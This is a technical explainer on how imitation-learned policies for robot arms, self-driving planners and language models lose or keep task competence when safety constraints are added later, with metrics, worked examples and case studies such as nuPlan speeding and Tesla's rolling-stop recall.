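# What happens to task competence when constraints are imposed after imitation learning

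## Imitation learning, constraints and the ways to combine them

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recordings of someone who already does it. For example, suppose a robot arm has to lift a can off a cluttered table and drop it into a bin. People steer the arm through the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings at each moment and the command that followed. A learning program then fits a rule to these records. After the arm has learned the task, its owner adds the constraint that it must not touch anything except the can.

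In *RAIL*, Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024) built nearly this case in simulation using 184 demonstrations, and they had to specify the requirement explicitly. The gripper may touch the can, but once the arm is placing the can in the bin, the can may not hit anything either. Every joint also has position and speed limits.

We can ask of both cars and language models how much of a learned skill survives a constraint imposed afterwards, so the same terms apply to both. The demonstrator is the person or system whose recorded behaviour the machine imitates. A policy is a rule that takes the current situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The base policy is the policy learned by imitation, before any constraint is imposed. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

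### Copying a demonstrator

Behaviour cloning is the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning. Every recorded moment becomes a training example, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer, and the program searches for the policy that best predicts those answers. This is ordinary supervised learning, the technique used to teach programs to label photographs. During training, the policy does not act in the world and receives no score for doing the task well. The demonstrator does not have to be good at the task either. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the aim as doing about as well as the demonstrator on a measure of success that the learner never observes.

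Imitation learning is attractive because many tasks are easy to show but hard to describe. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau drove a vehicle while a computer recorded coarse camera images and steering angles, then trained a small neural network to predict steering angles from new images. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) presents that work as the start of the field and uses a smaller version, a car in a video game, to show how imitation learning can fail.

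The game policy passed the usual checks. It predicted the human player's steering about as well on new recordings as on those it had trained on, and a simple linear rule was adequate for the job. Yet it left the road three or four times a lap, and more recordings did not fix the problem. Bagnell's explanation is that the policy eventually steers a little differently from the human, which puts the car slightly off the centre of the road, so the next image looks unlike most of the training images. The policy is more likely to make another error on an unfamiliar image, and that error takes the car nearer the edge. The human almost never drove there, so the recordings offer almost no guidance, and the car goes off the road.

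This is a case of distribution shift, in which the policy encounters situations that its training data did not cover. In most supervised learning the shift has outside causes, but in imitation learning the policy's own actions cause it, because each action affects the next situation.

Errors that lead to further errors are called compounding errors, and a rough calculation shows how fast they can accumulate. Suppose an episode has T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the demonstrator visited. In the worst case, it never returns to those situations after its first error. The first error occurs at any given step with probability at most ε, and every step from then on is bad. Adding these up gives roughly εT²/2 bad steps per episode, whereas independent errors would give εT. With an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 100 steps,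 that is about five bad steps instead of 0.1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the first general quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

The harm done by one error depends on whether recovery is possible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this. Let u be the largest extra loss that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Over an episode of T steps, a policy that errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches has an extra loss of at most uTε. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, this loss therefore grows only linearly with T. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, aims to produce such a policy. It runs the current policy, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers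 to the data and trains again. In Bagnell's game, this brought failures close to zero with the same number of examples. DAgger needs a demonstrator who stays available, which many projects do not have.

Theorists disagree less than they seem to about how badly errors compound, because their results rest on different assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm beats the quadratic rate, even one that can query the demonstrator during training. Foster and colleagues then found assumptions under which episode length stops mattering. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which scores a policy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's actual choice. The total reward for an episode must stay within a fixed range, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step and be able to represent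 the demonstrator's own rule.

The problem is worse for robots, whose actions are quantities, such as forces or joint angles, that a policy never copies exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that error in operation can exceed error on the training data by a factor exponential in the number of steps, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. The proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished from the recordings, and shows that a policy that copies the demonstrator well enough for one will destabilise the other. The result covers smooth policies without much randomness. Training on sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth, and so can policies that commit to several actions at a time or generate actions by a more elaborate random process (diffusion policies).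 Jung and colleagues' can-picking policies were of these latter kinds.

A constraint can also push a policy into unfamiliar situations. If the constraint stops the arm from taking a learned action, the arm ends up somewhere else, and the recordings may contain no example of what to do there.

### Rewards, constraints, and how strict a constraint is

A reward is a number that measures how well the task is going, and a constraint is a limit on behaviour stated separately from the task. In its general formulation, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses one function for the goal and a separate set of functions for what the robot must not do.

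An alternative to the second set is to subtract points for bad behaviour. Suppose delivering the can earns 100 points and each contact with another object loses 30. An arm that knocks over a glass on the way and still delivers scores 70, while an arm that stops because it sees no clear path scores 0, so breaking the glass scores higher than stopping. A larger penalty changes the rate at which a delivery makes up for contacts, but there is still a rate, and somebody has to guess it in advance.

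A hard constraint must hold at every moment of every episode, however much it reduces task performance. For Jung and colleagues, this means that the robot never overlaps an obstacle, even between commands, when a fast arm can pass through a thin object without the collision being detected at any checkpoint. With a soft constraint, the designer penalises violations or keeps their average below some level. Brunke and colleagues add an intermediate grade, a constraint that must hold with at least a stated probability. They also point out that any guarantee depends on the assumptions in the formulation. A hard constraint against collisions protects only the objects represented in the system, at their estimated positions.

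The standard mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of situations, or states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each action in each state. The constrained version adds a cost for each action in each state and a limit d on the total. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

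$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

where s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. In words: earn as much reward as possible on average, while keeping the average cost at or below d. Many authors also discount later steps, so that they count for less. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, allow several costs at once, each with its own limit.

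The limit applies only to the average cost. Suppose each unwanted contact costs 1 and d is 0.1. A policy that makes one contact in every ten episodes satisfies the limit, and so does one that makes none for 99 episodes and ten in the hundredth. Despite its name, then, the formula normally describes a soft constraint, and Brunke and colleagues place it in the weakest grade of safety. It does still limit how often contacts occur. The chance of at least one contact in an episode can't exceed the average number of contacts, so d = 0.1 also means that at most one episode in ten includes any contact. If costs are never negative, setting d to zero makes the constraint hard, because the average can be zero only if violations have zero probability.

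*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint. Some bound the total cost over an episode, and others bound the cost at each step. Some require the bound to hold on average, and others require it to hold with probability 1. Two systems described as "constrained" can therefore offer very different protection.

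### Pretraining a language model as imitation

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of existing text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Training the model to give high probability to the token that came next is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. The resulting model is a base policy in the same sense as the can-fetching arm.

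A language model trained by imitation learns to continue text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can affect every later token. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second source of growing error, which would remain even without this mismatch and appears when no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the text exactly. Because the same parameters have to serve every kind of text and the loss adds up over the whole sequence, a rare kind that the model fits badly can pull the parameters away from what suits the common kinds. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for any objective that adds up token-by-token losses, the resulting error can exceed that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the length of the text. For a simple class of models with only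 two tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method that reduces this factor to the square root of the length. They also showed, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method that must return a model of that class can do better in general.

The comparison is loose in at least two places. The first is physical. When an arm moves, friction, weight and the things it bumps into decide what happens next, and nobody knows all of that exactly. When a language model emits a token, the next situation is the old text with the token added at the end. Nothing slips or topples, the exponential result for continuous actions does not carry over, and a program can read a whole answer and throw it away before a person sees it. An arm cannot take back a broken glass. (A language model that runs commands or sends messages is acting on an outside world again, and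 loses part of this advantage.)

The other difference is in the demonstrators, and it probably matters more. Whoever steered the arm was trying to put the can in the bin. The writers of a pretraining corpus wanted to inform, sell, amuse, pass an exam or insult a stranger, and some were bad at it. A mixture of authors still defines one probability for each next token, so the mathematics changes little, but "as good as the demonstrator" no longer has a single meaning because the authors shared no single task on which to compare them. They also differed in compliance. Some would have refused to explain how to make a poison and others explained it gladly, so a model that imitates all of them has learned both kinds of reply, and the prompt does much to determine which one it gives. A rule against harmful answers has to separate behaviours that pretraining mixed together, and it is harder to write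 down than a rule about overlapping volumes.

### Four places to impose a constraint

A designer can combine demonstrations with a constraint at four points, only one of which comes before the base policy is finished.

- At run time, a separate module called a safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe, leaving the policy itself as it was.
- During imitation, the designer builds the limit into the training, either as a penalty added to the loss or, as Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, do, as a final layer that converts every action into a safe one while the policy is still learning.
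- In later reinforcement learning, the base policy continues to learn by trial and error, seeking reward while keeping its cost below a limit, as in the formula above.
- In repair, an engineer finds where the trained policy breaks the constraint and alters its parameters or structure to correct those cases, while trying to leave the rest of its behaviour alone.

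## How to measure what a constraint costs

Whichever of these four points a designer chooses, someone then has to measure how much of the policy's skill remains. The success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task, is misleading on its own because a policy can complete a task by breaking the constraint.

### Success, violations and safe success

In one task from *SafeStage*, a set of simulated tests for robot arms (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the robot must move a coffee can, which has a bottle standing on it, onto a plate. A policy that grabs the can straight away knocks the bottle down, but an ordinary goal check still records a success because the can ends up on the plate. The safe way is to move the bottle first. Each of the 97 tasks has at least one safe solution. Four pretrained policies completed the task in 33.7% of episodes, but only 9.8%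 of episodes were both successful and safe, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe.

To state the measures exactly, let Sᵢ be 1 if the policy completes the task in episode i and 0 if it does not. Let Vᵢ be 1 if the policy breaks the constraint at any point in that episode, and 0 otherwise. Over N episodes,

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i,\qquad \text{violation rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i V_i,\qquad \text{safe success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(1-V_i)$$

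The success rate minus the safe success rate is the rate of unsafe success.

The violation rate is just as misleading on its own, since a robot that never moves violates no constraints. Of the four policies, the one that least often left a hazard behind at the end of a task also had the lowest success rate, at 11%. It may rarely have got as far as putting anything down. Luo and colleagues also tried adding a warning about the specific hazard to the robot's instructions, but this mostly made the policies complete fewer tasks. Unsafe successes fell from 23.9% to 16.1% of episodes, and safe successes fell from 9.8% to 5.9%.

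Safe success catches both problems, but it treats all failures alike. An arm that stops in front of an obstacle scores zero, and so does one that smashes the obstacle and then drops the can. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore sort episodes into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures in *ForesightSafety-VLA*. The distinction matters because a weak policy can still be unsafe. Among the four policies they scored in full, the weakest broke a safety rule in 54% of its failures and the strongest in 29%.

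It also matters whether a violation rate counts episodes or steps, and for a hard constraint the episode is the right unit. In a maze test by Jung and colleagues, an imitation policy reached the goal every time and collided with a wall on about 5% of its steps. Only 15% of its episodes were free of violations, which included exceeding a speed limit as well as collisions.

A yes-or-no count of violations doesn't measure how severe they were. Under a limit of 200 newtons, contacts of 201 and 500 newtons count the same, so *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for how far the worst violation exceeded the limit. The count also omits near misses, so Lyu and colleagues record how long a policy stays inside a warning margin around each limit. These additions help in choosing between two policies that both break the constraint or both only just keep it.

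A constraint can slow a policy without lowering its success rate. Completion time, the average number of steps per episode, measures this slowdown. A safety filter nearly doubled it for one of Jung and colleagues' can-picking policies. Researchers should compare completion times on the same starting scenes and state how they treat failures, because otherwise a policy that gives up on every difficult scene will look fast.

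### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose a base policy succeeds in 80% of episodes, but in only 70% after a constraint is imposed. Any policy that obeys the constraint may lose some of those ten percentage points, for instance because in some scenes a can is wedged between glasses with no clear route to it. The rest of the drop comes from imposing the constraint after the policy had learned the task, or from a poor method of imposing it, and only this part is a reason to change the timing or the method.

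Write J(π) for the task performance of a policy π, here its success rate. Let π₀ be the base policy, π_c the policy constrained after imitation, and J*_C the best performance of any policy that obeys the constraint. Then

$$\underbrace{J(\pi_0)-J(\pi_c)}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{J(\pi_0)-J^*_C}_{\text{unavoidable cost}}+\underbrace{J^*_C-J(\pi_c)}_{\text{cost of late imposition}}$$

The cost of late imposition cannot be negative if π_c obeys the constraint, since J*_C is by definition the best that an obedient policy can do. The unavoidable cost can be negative, because a base policy copies imperfect people imperfectly and may do worse than the best obedient policy. If the best obedient policy would succeed in 95% of episodes, the unavoidable cost in the example is 80 − 95 = −15 points, and the cost of late imposition is 95 − 70 = 25 points. The total is still 10 points, but the constraint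 itself did not cause the loss. A good enough method of imposing it would have left the policy better at its task than before, and an observer would have concluded that the constraint improved the policy.

A constraint can also appear to help because the measure of success has changed. In Jung and colleagues' can-picking test, a filter cut one policy's raw success from 78% to 68% and raised its safe success from 58% to 68%. The results differ because only raw success counts the times the base policy succeeded by pushing things aside. In the formula above, J(π₀) is raw success, so the total includes whatever the base policy gained by breaking the rules.

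Nobody knows J*_C for a realistic task. Any obedient policy gives a lower bound, and finding a better one moves part of the loss from the unavoidable portion to the portion caused by imposing the constraint late. Fan and colleagues looked for the unavoidable portion by running many policies on the same tasks and recording, for each task, the lowest share of unsafe successes that any policy achieved. That share was above zero on 26 of 58 tasks. On one of them, taking an object out of a drawer and putting it on a counter, every success by every policy broke a rule. This suggests that the task, or the rule as written, forces the violation, but they point out that it isn't proof, since the policies might share a flaw. A single success that broke no rule would show that the violation is avoidable.

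### Two policies with the same success rate

Some of the loss is predictable from how the base policy's successes and violations overlap. For example, two base policies might each attempt the same task 100 times from the same starting situation.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes | 30 | 70 |
| Unsafe successes | 50 | 10 |
| Safe failures | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe failures | 10 | 10 |
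| Raw success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Safe success after stopping every violating episode | 30% | 70% |
| Safe success after resampling until safe | 75% | 87.5% |
| Smallest KL divergence from the base policy | 0.92 nats | 0.22 nats |

The crudest way to impose the constraint is to stop any episode just before it violates the constraint and count that episode as a failure. Policies A and B then keep their 30 and 70 safe successes, respectively.

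Suppose the system could draw a whole course of action from the policy, discard it if it contains a violation, and draw again until one passes. Only the safe episodes would remain, in their original proportions. Policy A has 40 safe episodes, 30 of them successful, so its success rate would be 75%. Policy B has 80, 70 of them successful, so its rate would be 87.5%.

Policy B ends up above its original 80% success rate because it succeeded in only half of its unsafe episodes. Policy A succeeded in 50 of its 60 unsafe episodes, a higher rate than in its safe ones, so breaking the constraint was part of how it did the task.

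Resampling, where possible, also puts bounds on the two parts of the loss, because it produces an obedient policy and J*_C must be at least as high as that policy's score. Stopping policy A's violating episodes lowers its score by 50 points. At most 5 of these are unavoidable, and at least 45 come from the crudeness of stopping. Policy B loses 10 points, of which the unavoidable part is at most −7.5 and the part due to late imposition is at least 17.5.

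The episodes need to start from the same situation. If policy A's 40 safe episodes all came from easy scenes and it always broke the constraint in the other 60 scenes, resampling would not help in those 60. Pooling results from a varied test set can therefore make resampling look more effective than it would be.

### The closest policy with no violations

Resampling until safe has a further property that makes it a natural reference point: of all the ways to remove every violation, it changes the base policy's behaviour least. The measure of change is the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let τ stand for a complete episode, π₀(τ) for the probability that the base policy produces it, and p(τ) for its probability under some new distribution. The divergence of p from the base is

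$$D(p\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

Let P(safe) be the probability that an episode of the base policy contains no violation. Conditioning the base policy on safety means giving every unsafe episode probability zero and dividing the probability of every safe one by P(safe), so that they add up to one again. Call the result g. For safe episodes, then, π₀(τ) = P(safe) · g(τ). If p contains no violations either, we can substitute this into the formula and get

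$$D(p\,\|\,\pi_0)=D(p\,\|\,g)-\log P(\text{safe})$$

The last term is the same for every p. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals g. So g is the distribution with no violations that is closest to the base policy, and its distance from that policy is −log P(safe). With natural logarithms, the example gives −log 0.4 = 0.92 nats for policy A and −log 0.8 = 0.22 nats for policy B. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) presents this argument for text and uses g as the ideal target. This target preserves what the base policy learned in the sense that any two safe episodes keep the same relative odds.

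This result is useful even without resampling, because many training methods limit how far a policy may move from its starting point in KL divergence. Under a limit of 0.5 nats, measured as above, policy B could in principle become perfectly safe, but no method could make policy A perfectly safe. The distance to the nearest safe distribution also grows with the length of the task. A policy with an independent 1% chance of a violation at each step gets through 100 steps safely only 37% of the time, which makes that distance about 1 nat.

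However, the closest policy isn't necessarily the best one. Policy A's conditioned version succeeds in 75% of episodes, while a policy that learned a different technique might succeed in 95%. In some situations, even the conditioned version is unattainable.

The most important factor is chance in the environment. Safe episodes result partly from good actions and partly from good luck, and a policy can copy only the actions. An example from Russo (2026), *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, can be adapted to safety. A robot has two routes, one safe 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the base policy picks each equally often. Suppose we keep only the safe episodes. A policy that copies the choices made in them takes the better route 50.5% of the time and is safe in 50.005% of its own episodes, compared with 50% for the base policy. Always taking the better route would give 50.5%.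 Russo proves that copying the selected episodes exactly can't reduce the rate of the outcome selected for, but it may barely raise it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) had already described this failure in policies trained to aim for a chosen outcome.

A language model that only writes text doesn't have this problem, because random outside events don't affect its answers and a program can discard the bad ones. A robot has to check its plans in a model of the world before it moves, so resampling helps only as far as that model predicts correctly.

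Resampling also fails if the base policy never behaves safely in some situation, because P(safe) is then zero, the distance is infinite and the search never ends. Luo and colleagues' policies came close to this on tasks like the can with the bottle on top, where they broke the constraint in 88 to 96% of episodes. Even the few safe episodes may be of little use if they are safe only because the arm missed the can.

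Training alone generally can't produce g either. Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning a language model never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero, so forbidden text remains possible. Deleting the forbidden token at each step enforces the constraint, but the resulting distribution differs from g. Suppose a model starts half of its phrases with "very" and half with "rather". It follows "very" with "bad" 90% of the time and "big" 10% of the time, and always follows "rather" with "big". If "bad" is forbidden, conditioning gives "very big" a probability of only 9%, because most phrases that started with "very" would have broken the rule. Deleting "bad" after the model has already chosen "very" gives "very big" a probability of 50%. A filter that corrects a robot one action at a time has a similar weakness, since it intervenes only after the policy has moved toward a violation. Kim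 and colleagues also prove, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, that no efficient token-by-token model can match g in general. They therefore combine training with a check on each finished answer.

### The safety tax

Researchers on language models usually report a single number, the safety tax (or alignment tax), for the ability that a model loses in safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it formally. Let θ₀ be the model's parameters before safety training, θ its parameters afterwards, and J_r its average score on harmless reasoning problems such as mathematics and programming. The tax is

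$$T_r=\max\big(J_r(\theta_0)-J_r(\theta),\;0\big)$$

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead uses the plain difference, without the floor at zero. This is the better choice because the floor hides gains, such as the rise from 73.4 to 73.8 that Sun and colleagues' own method produced in one model. The floor also biases averages. If safety training has no effect, and one run scores two points above the original by chance while another scores two points below, the plain differences average zero but the taxes average one.

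In the two-part split, this kind of tax is entirely a cost of late imposition. The constraint forbids only harmful answers, so a model could refuse harmful requests and still solve harmless algebra problems exactly as before. The unavoidable cost on these problems is therefore zero or less. The same holds for the broader measure in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), the loss of usefulness on requests where a helpful reply is both safe and expected. It holds less well for requests whose wording leaves the purpose open, because any rule based only on the wording must refuse some harmless people or help some dangerous ones.

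A bigger weakness of the tax is that it leaves out how much safety the training achieved, so doing nothing has a tax of zero. In Sun and colleagues' results for a model with seven billion parameters, a brief round of fine-tuning on safe answers lowered general ability by 1.6 points, while STAR-1, an existing method that also fine-tunes on examples of safe reasoning, lowered it by 4.0. The brief round had the lower tax, but it raised the average safety score only from 44 to 50, while STAR-1 raised it to 83.

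*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) deals with this by dividing the loss in usefulness by the gain in safety. For the figures above, the brief round loses 0.28 points of usefulness per point of safety and STAR-1 loses 0.10, so the order reverses. The ratio still assumes that each point of safety reduces usefulness by about the same amount, and it becomes meaningless when the gain in safety is close to zero.

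A sounder solution is to vary the strength of each method and compare the methods at the same level of safety. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tests a method that mixes the predictions of a second, safety-trained model into those of the base model as it writes. Raising the mixing weight from 0.10 to 0.50 increased refusals of harmful requests from 38% to 91%, and raising it further to 0.75 added nothing. By 0.50, over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, had risen from 6.7% to 24.4% on one test. Because a method's side effects vary with its setting, someone who compares methods at only one setting each can choose settings that favour the method they prefer. For a hard constraint, the methods have to be compared at zero violations.

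### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison requires equal safety and, for methods that train the policy further, a control. The control is the same base policy, given the same amount of extra training on the task without the constraint. It is needed because extra training changes a policy even when no constraint is involved. Suppose a base policy succeeds in 80% of episodes both before and after constrained training, while the control reaches 86%. The constraint then reduced success by six percentage points, a loss that a comparison with the base policy alone would miss. The error can also go the other way, when the extra training itself damages old skills and the loss is wrongly attributed to the constraint. A run-time filter doesn't need this control because it involves no training.

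Safety scores need the control as much as task scores do. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on two safety-trained language models succeeded more often after the models were fine-tuned on only one kind of harmless data (mathematics problems, sentences labelled by sentiment, or code).

The last condition is to repeat the training with several random seeds, because differences between seeds can easily exceed the effect under study. A seed is a number that determines chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained the same small model on the same data with the same settings, and got harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), over-refusal was the least stable measure, differing by up to eight percentage points between two seeds.

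Fan and colleagues trained a robot policy to prefer its own safe successes to its unsafe ones, and reported both the best of three seeds and the average. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 94.5% with the best seed and to 90.8% on average. The success rate started at 99.5% and rose to 100% with the best seed but fell to 98.7% on average, so reporting only the best seed would have hidden the apparent drop in competence.

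The number of test episodes also limits how precisely success and violation rates can be measured. By the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a proportion's uncertainty, 80 successes in 100 episodes are compatible with a true success rate from about 71% to 87%. Even zero violations in 100 episodes are compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 4%. Such calculations should be more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

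## Checking whether the demonstrators break the constraint

How much a constraint reduces task competence depends partly on whether the demonstrators already obeyed it. If they did, the recordings show the task done within the limit, but if they broke it whenever it slowed them down, the base policy has probably learned to do the same. Anyone with the recordings can check this before training.

### The audit

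The audit needs a constraint checker, a program that reads a recorded episode and marks every step that breaks the constraint. Running it on all the demonstrations gives a violation rate, counted by episode as it is for a policy. The auditor then checks whether the violating demonstrations do the task better or faster than the others. Completion time is often more informative than success rate, because people who collect demonstrations tend to throw away failed attempts, which leaves both groups with success rates near 100%.

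Suppose 60 of 200 recordings of the can task include a contact with a glass. If those 60 took 14 seconds on average and the clean ones also took 14, the contacts probably saved no time. If the 60 took only 9 seconds, touching the glasses may have saved time, but the auditor has to compare similar scenes to be sure. Drivers, for example, can speed more easily on clear roads, where they would have made good time anyway. A crowded table can instead hide a real saving, because it causes both more contacts and slower deliveries. Comparing each person's violating recordings with their own obedient ones also helps, because an expert may be both quicker and more careful than a beginner.

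A check can cover only what was recorded. Camera images and joint angles don't show how hard the gripper pressed, and you can't check a speed log against speed limits without a map of those limits. A small sample can also miss violations. If none appear in 40 demonstrations, the 95% Wilson interval for the true violation rate still extends to almost 9%.

### Why demonstrators break a rule

If the audit finds that the demonstrators obey the constraint but the base policy breaks it, distribution shift is a likely cause, and more varied demonstrations should help. In this case, the constraint doesn't forbid anything the policy learned from the demonstrators.

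In other datasets, the demonstrators break the constraint incidentally. For example, a tired operator might clip a glass with the arm's elbow while moving a can to the bin, though the can would have reached the bin without the contact. A policy that copies this behavior resembles policy B in the earlier table, which succeeded less often in its unsafe episodes than in its safe ones. Preventing the contacts should barely lower the success rate and may even raise it.

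Imposing the constraint reduces competence most when the demonstrators succeed by breaking it, as when they shove the glass aside because that is the quickest way to the can. A policy trained on their recordings resembles policy A, most of whose successes broke the constraint. How much competence it loses depends on whether a safe technique exists and whether anybody demonstrated it. If some operators lifted the glass out of the way first, the policy has examples to fall back on. If none did, the policy may have no safe technique at all. As long as a safe technique exists, the loss comes from imposing the constraint late, and it is unavoidable only to the extent that even the best safe technique is slower or less reliable than shoving.

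One collection can contain all three patterns. The same driver may respect every red light, drift over lane markings without noticing, and speed to save time. The auditor therefore has to treat each rule separately.

### Speeding in driving data

nuPlan is a collection of more than 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities, which researchers use to train and test programs that plan a car's path. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, found speeding in over 10% of its training scenes. In some scenes, the driver also manoeuvred uncomfortably or came within a critically short time of a collision.

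Planners that learn only from such data can reproduce the speeding. Tang and colleagues tested two existing planners trained only on human driving, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, on a scene where the recorded driver exceeds the speed limit. Both planners also exceeded it. One scene isn't enough to tell how common this is, but the team's own planner provides broader evidence. It scored 96.6 out of 100 for keeping to speed limits after training only to predict human driving, and 99.5 after further training with rewards for following rules.

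A second comparison suggests that speeding helps with the task. Tang and colleagues repeated the later training without the reward for respecting speed limits, while still rewarding progress along the route. This planner scored 98.0 for progress and 92.3 for speed limits, compared with 91.9 and 99.5 for the planner trained with the speed reward. Speeding therefore seems to get a car further on these roads in the 15 seconds that each test lasts, so enforcing the limit removes an advantage. However, the comparison is between trained planners rather than human drivers, and the faster planner was also worse at avoiding collisions (94.8 against 97.3).

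Some of the six-point difference in progress may arise because progress is measured relative to the distance the recorded driver covered. Where that driver was speeding, a planner that obeys the limit scores lower however well it drives. Anyone who finds violations in the demonstrations should therefore check whether success is measured against those same demonstrations.

### Tesla and the stop signs

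The rolling stops that led Tesla to recall cars in 2022 came from a programmed feature, not a habit copied from drivers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function in October 2020 to a limited group testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had enabled it, visibility was good, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the function in all 53,822 affected cars, which it could do with a software update because the behaviour was a separate function.

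A larger recall of 362,758 cars followed in February 2023, partly because FSD could fail to stop completely at stop signs and might not respond adequately to changes in speed limits (Fortune, 2023). That software also relied on hand-written control code, so this recall isn't clear evidence of copied habits either.

Tesla's approach changed with version 12, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated on a livestream in August 2023. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of control code and version 12 had almost none (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). The new system had learned from videos of people driving Teslas, and no line of code told it to stop at stop signs. At one stop sign during the demonstration, the car slowed down but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said that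 only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

The 0.5% figure is uncertain because it comes from a spoken remark that two trade outlets reported differently. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first said about 5%, and his companion corrected him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs. The two versions describe very different training data. If Notebookcheck's version is right, most of the recorded stops could still be complete, because a driver who halts completely at 90% of stop signs has only about a 0.5% chance of doing so at 50 in a row (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). An auditor would have to count stops rather than drivers to find out.

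Tesla now relies on imitation in its case to European regulators for exemptions from driver-assistance rules. Its *Article 39* dashboard, which sets out the evidence, describes FSD as a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and says its way of choosing a path is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". One of the five exemptions would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

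To support that exemption, Tesla sampled 708 occasions in Europe on which the car exceeded the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This measures agreement with other drivers, the kind of people the system learned from, so it can't settle whether the car should obey the limit. Tesla in effect argues that some of the rules are the wrong constraints because they hold back a system that makes roads safer. It reports major collision rates 40 to 69% lower with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The company acknowledges that this comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather or time of day. The collision comparison also covers the whole system, including the supervising driver, so it provides little evidence about whether the speeding itself is safe.

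Copying human drivers doesn't explain every violation by a system of this kind. In 2025, NHTSA was investigating crashes in which FSD had entered junctions against a red light. In some incidents the car appeared to stop completely first, and several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Few drivers stop at a red light and then drive through it. A problem that recurs at one junction looks more like a failure to detect the signals there correctly than a habit learned from people.

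### Dropping or relabelling the bad demonstrations

The simplest remedy is to delete every demonstration that breaks the constraint and train on the rest. For speeding in nuPlan, this would remove somewhat more than a tenth of the training scenes. Deletion works well if the violations are incidental and other demonstrators obeyed the constraint in similar scenes. Otherwise, the training data no longer covers those situations. For example, if every recorded driver broke the speed limit on a short, busy slip road, the policy would have no examples of how to join traffic there, but would still have to handle that road once deployed. Deleting only the moments of violation doesn't solve this, and it can also leave the cause in the data. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may have started braking too late, several seconds before the violation.

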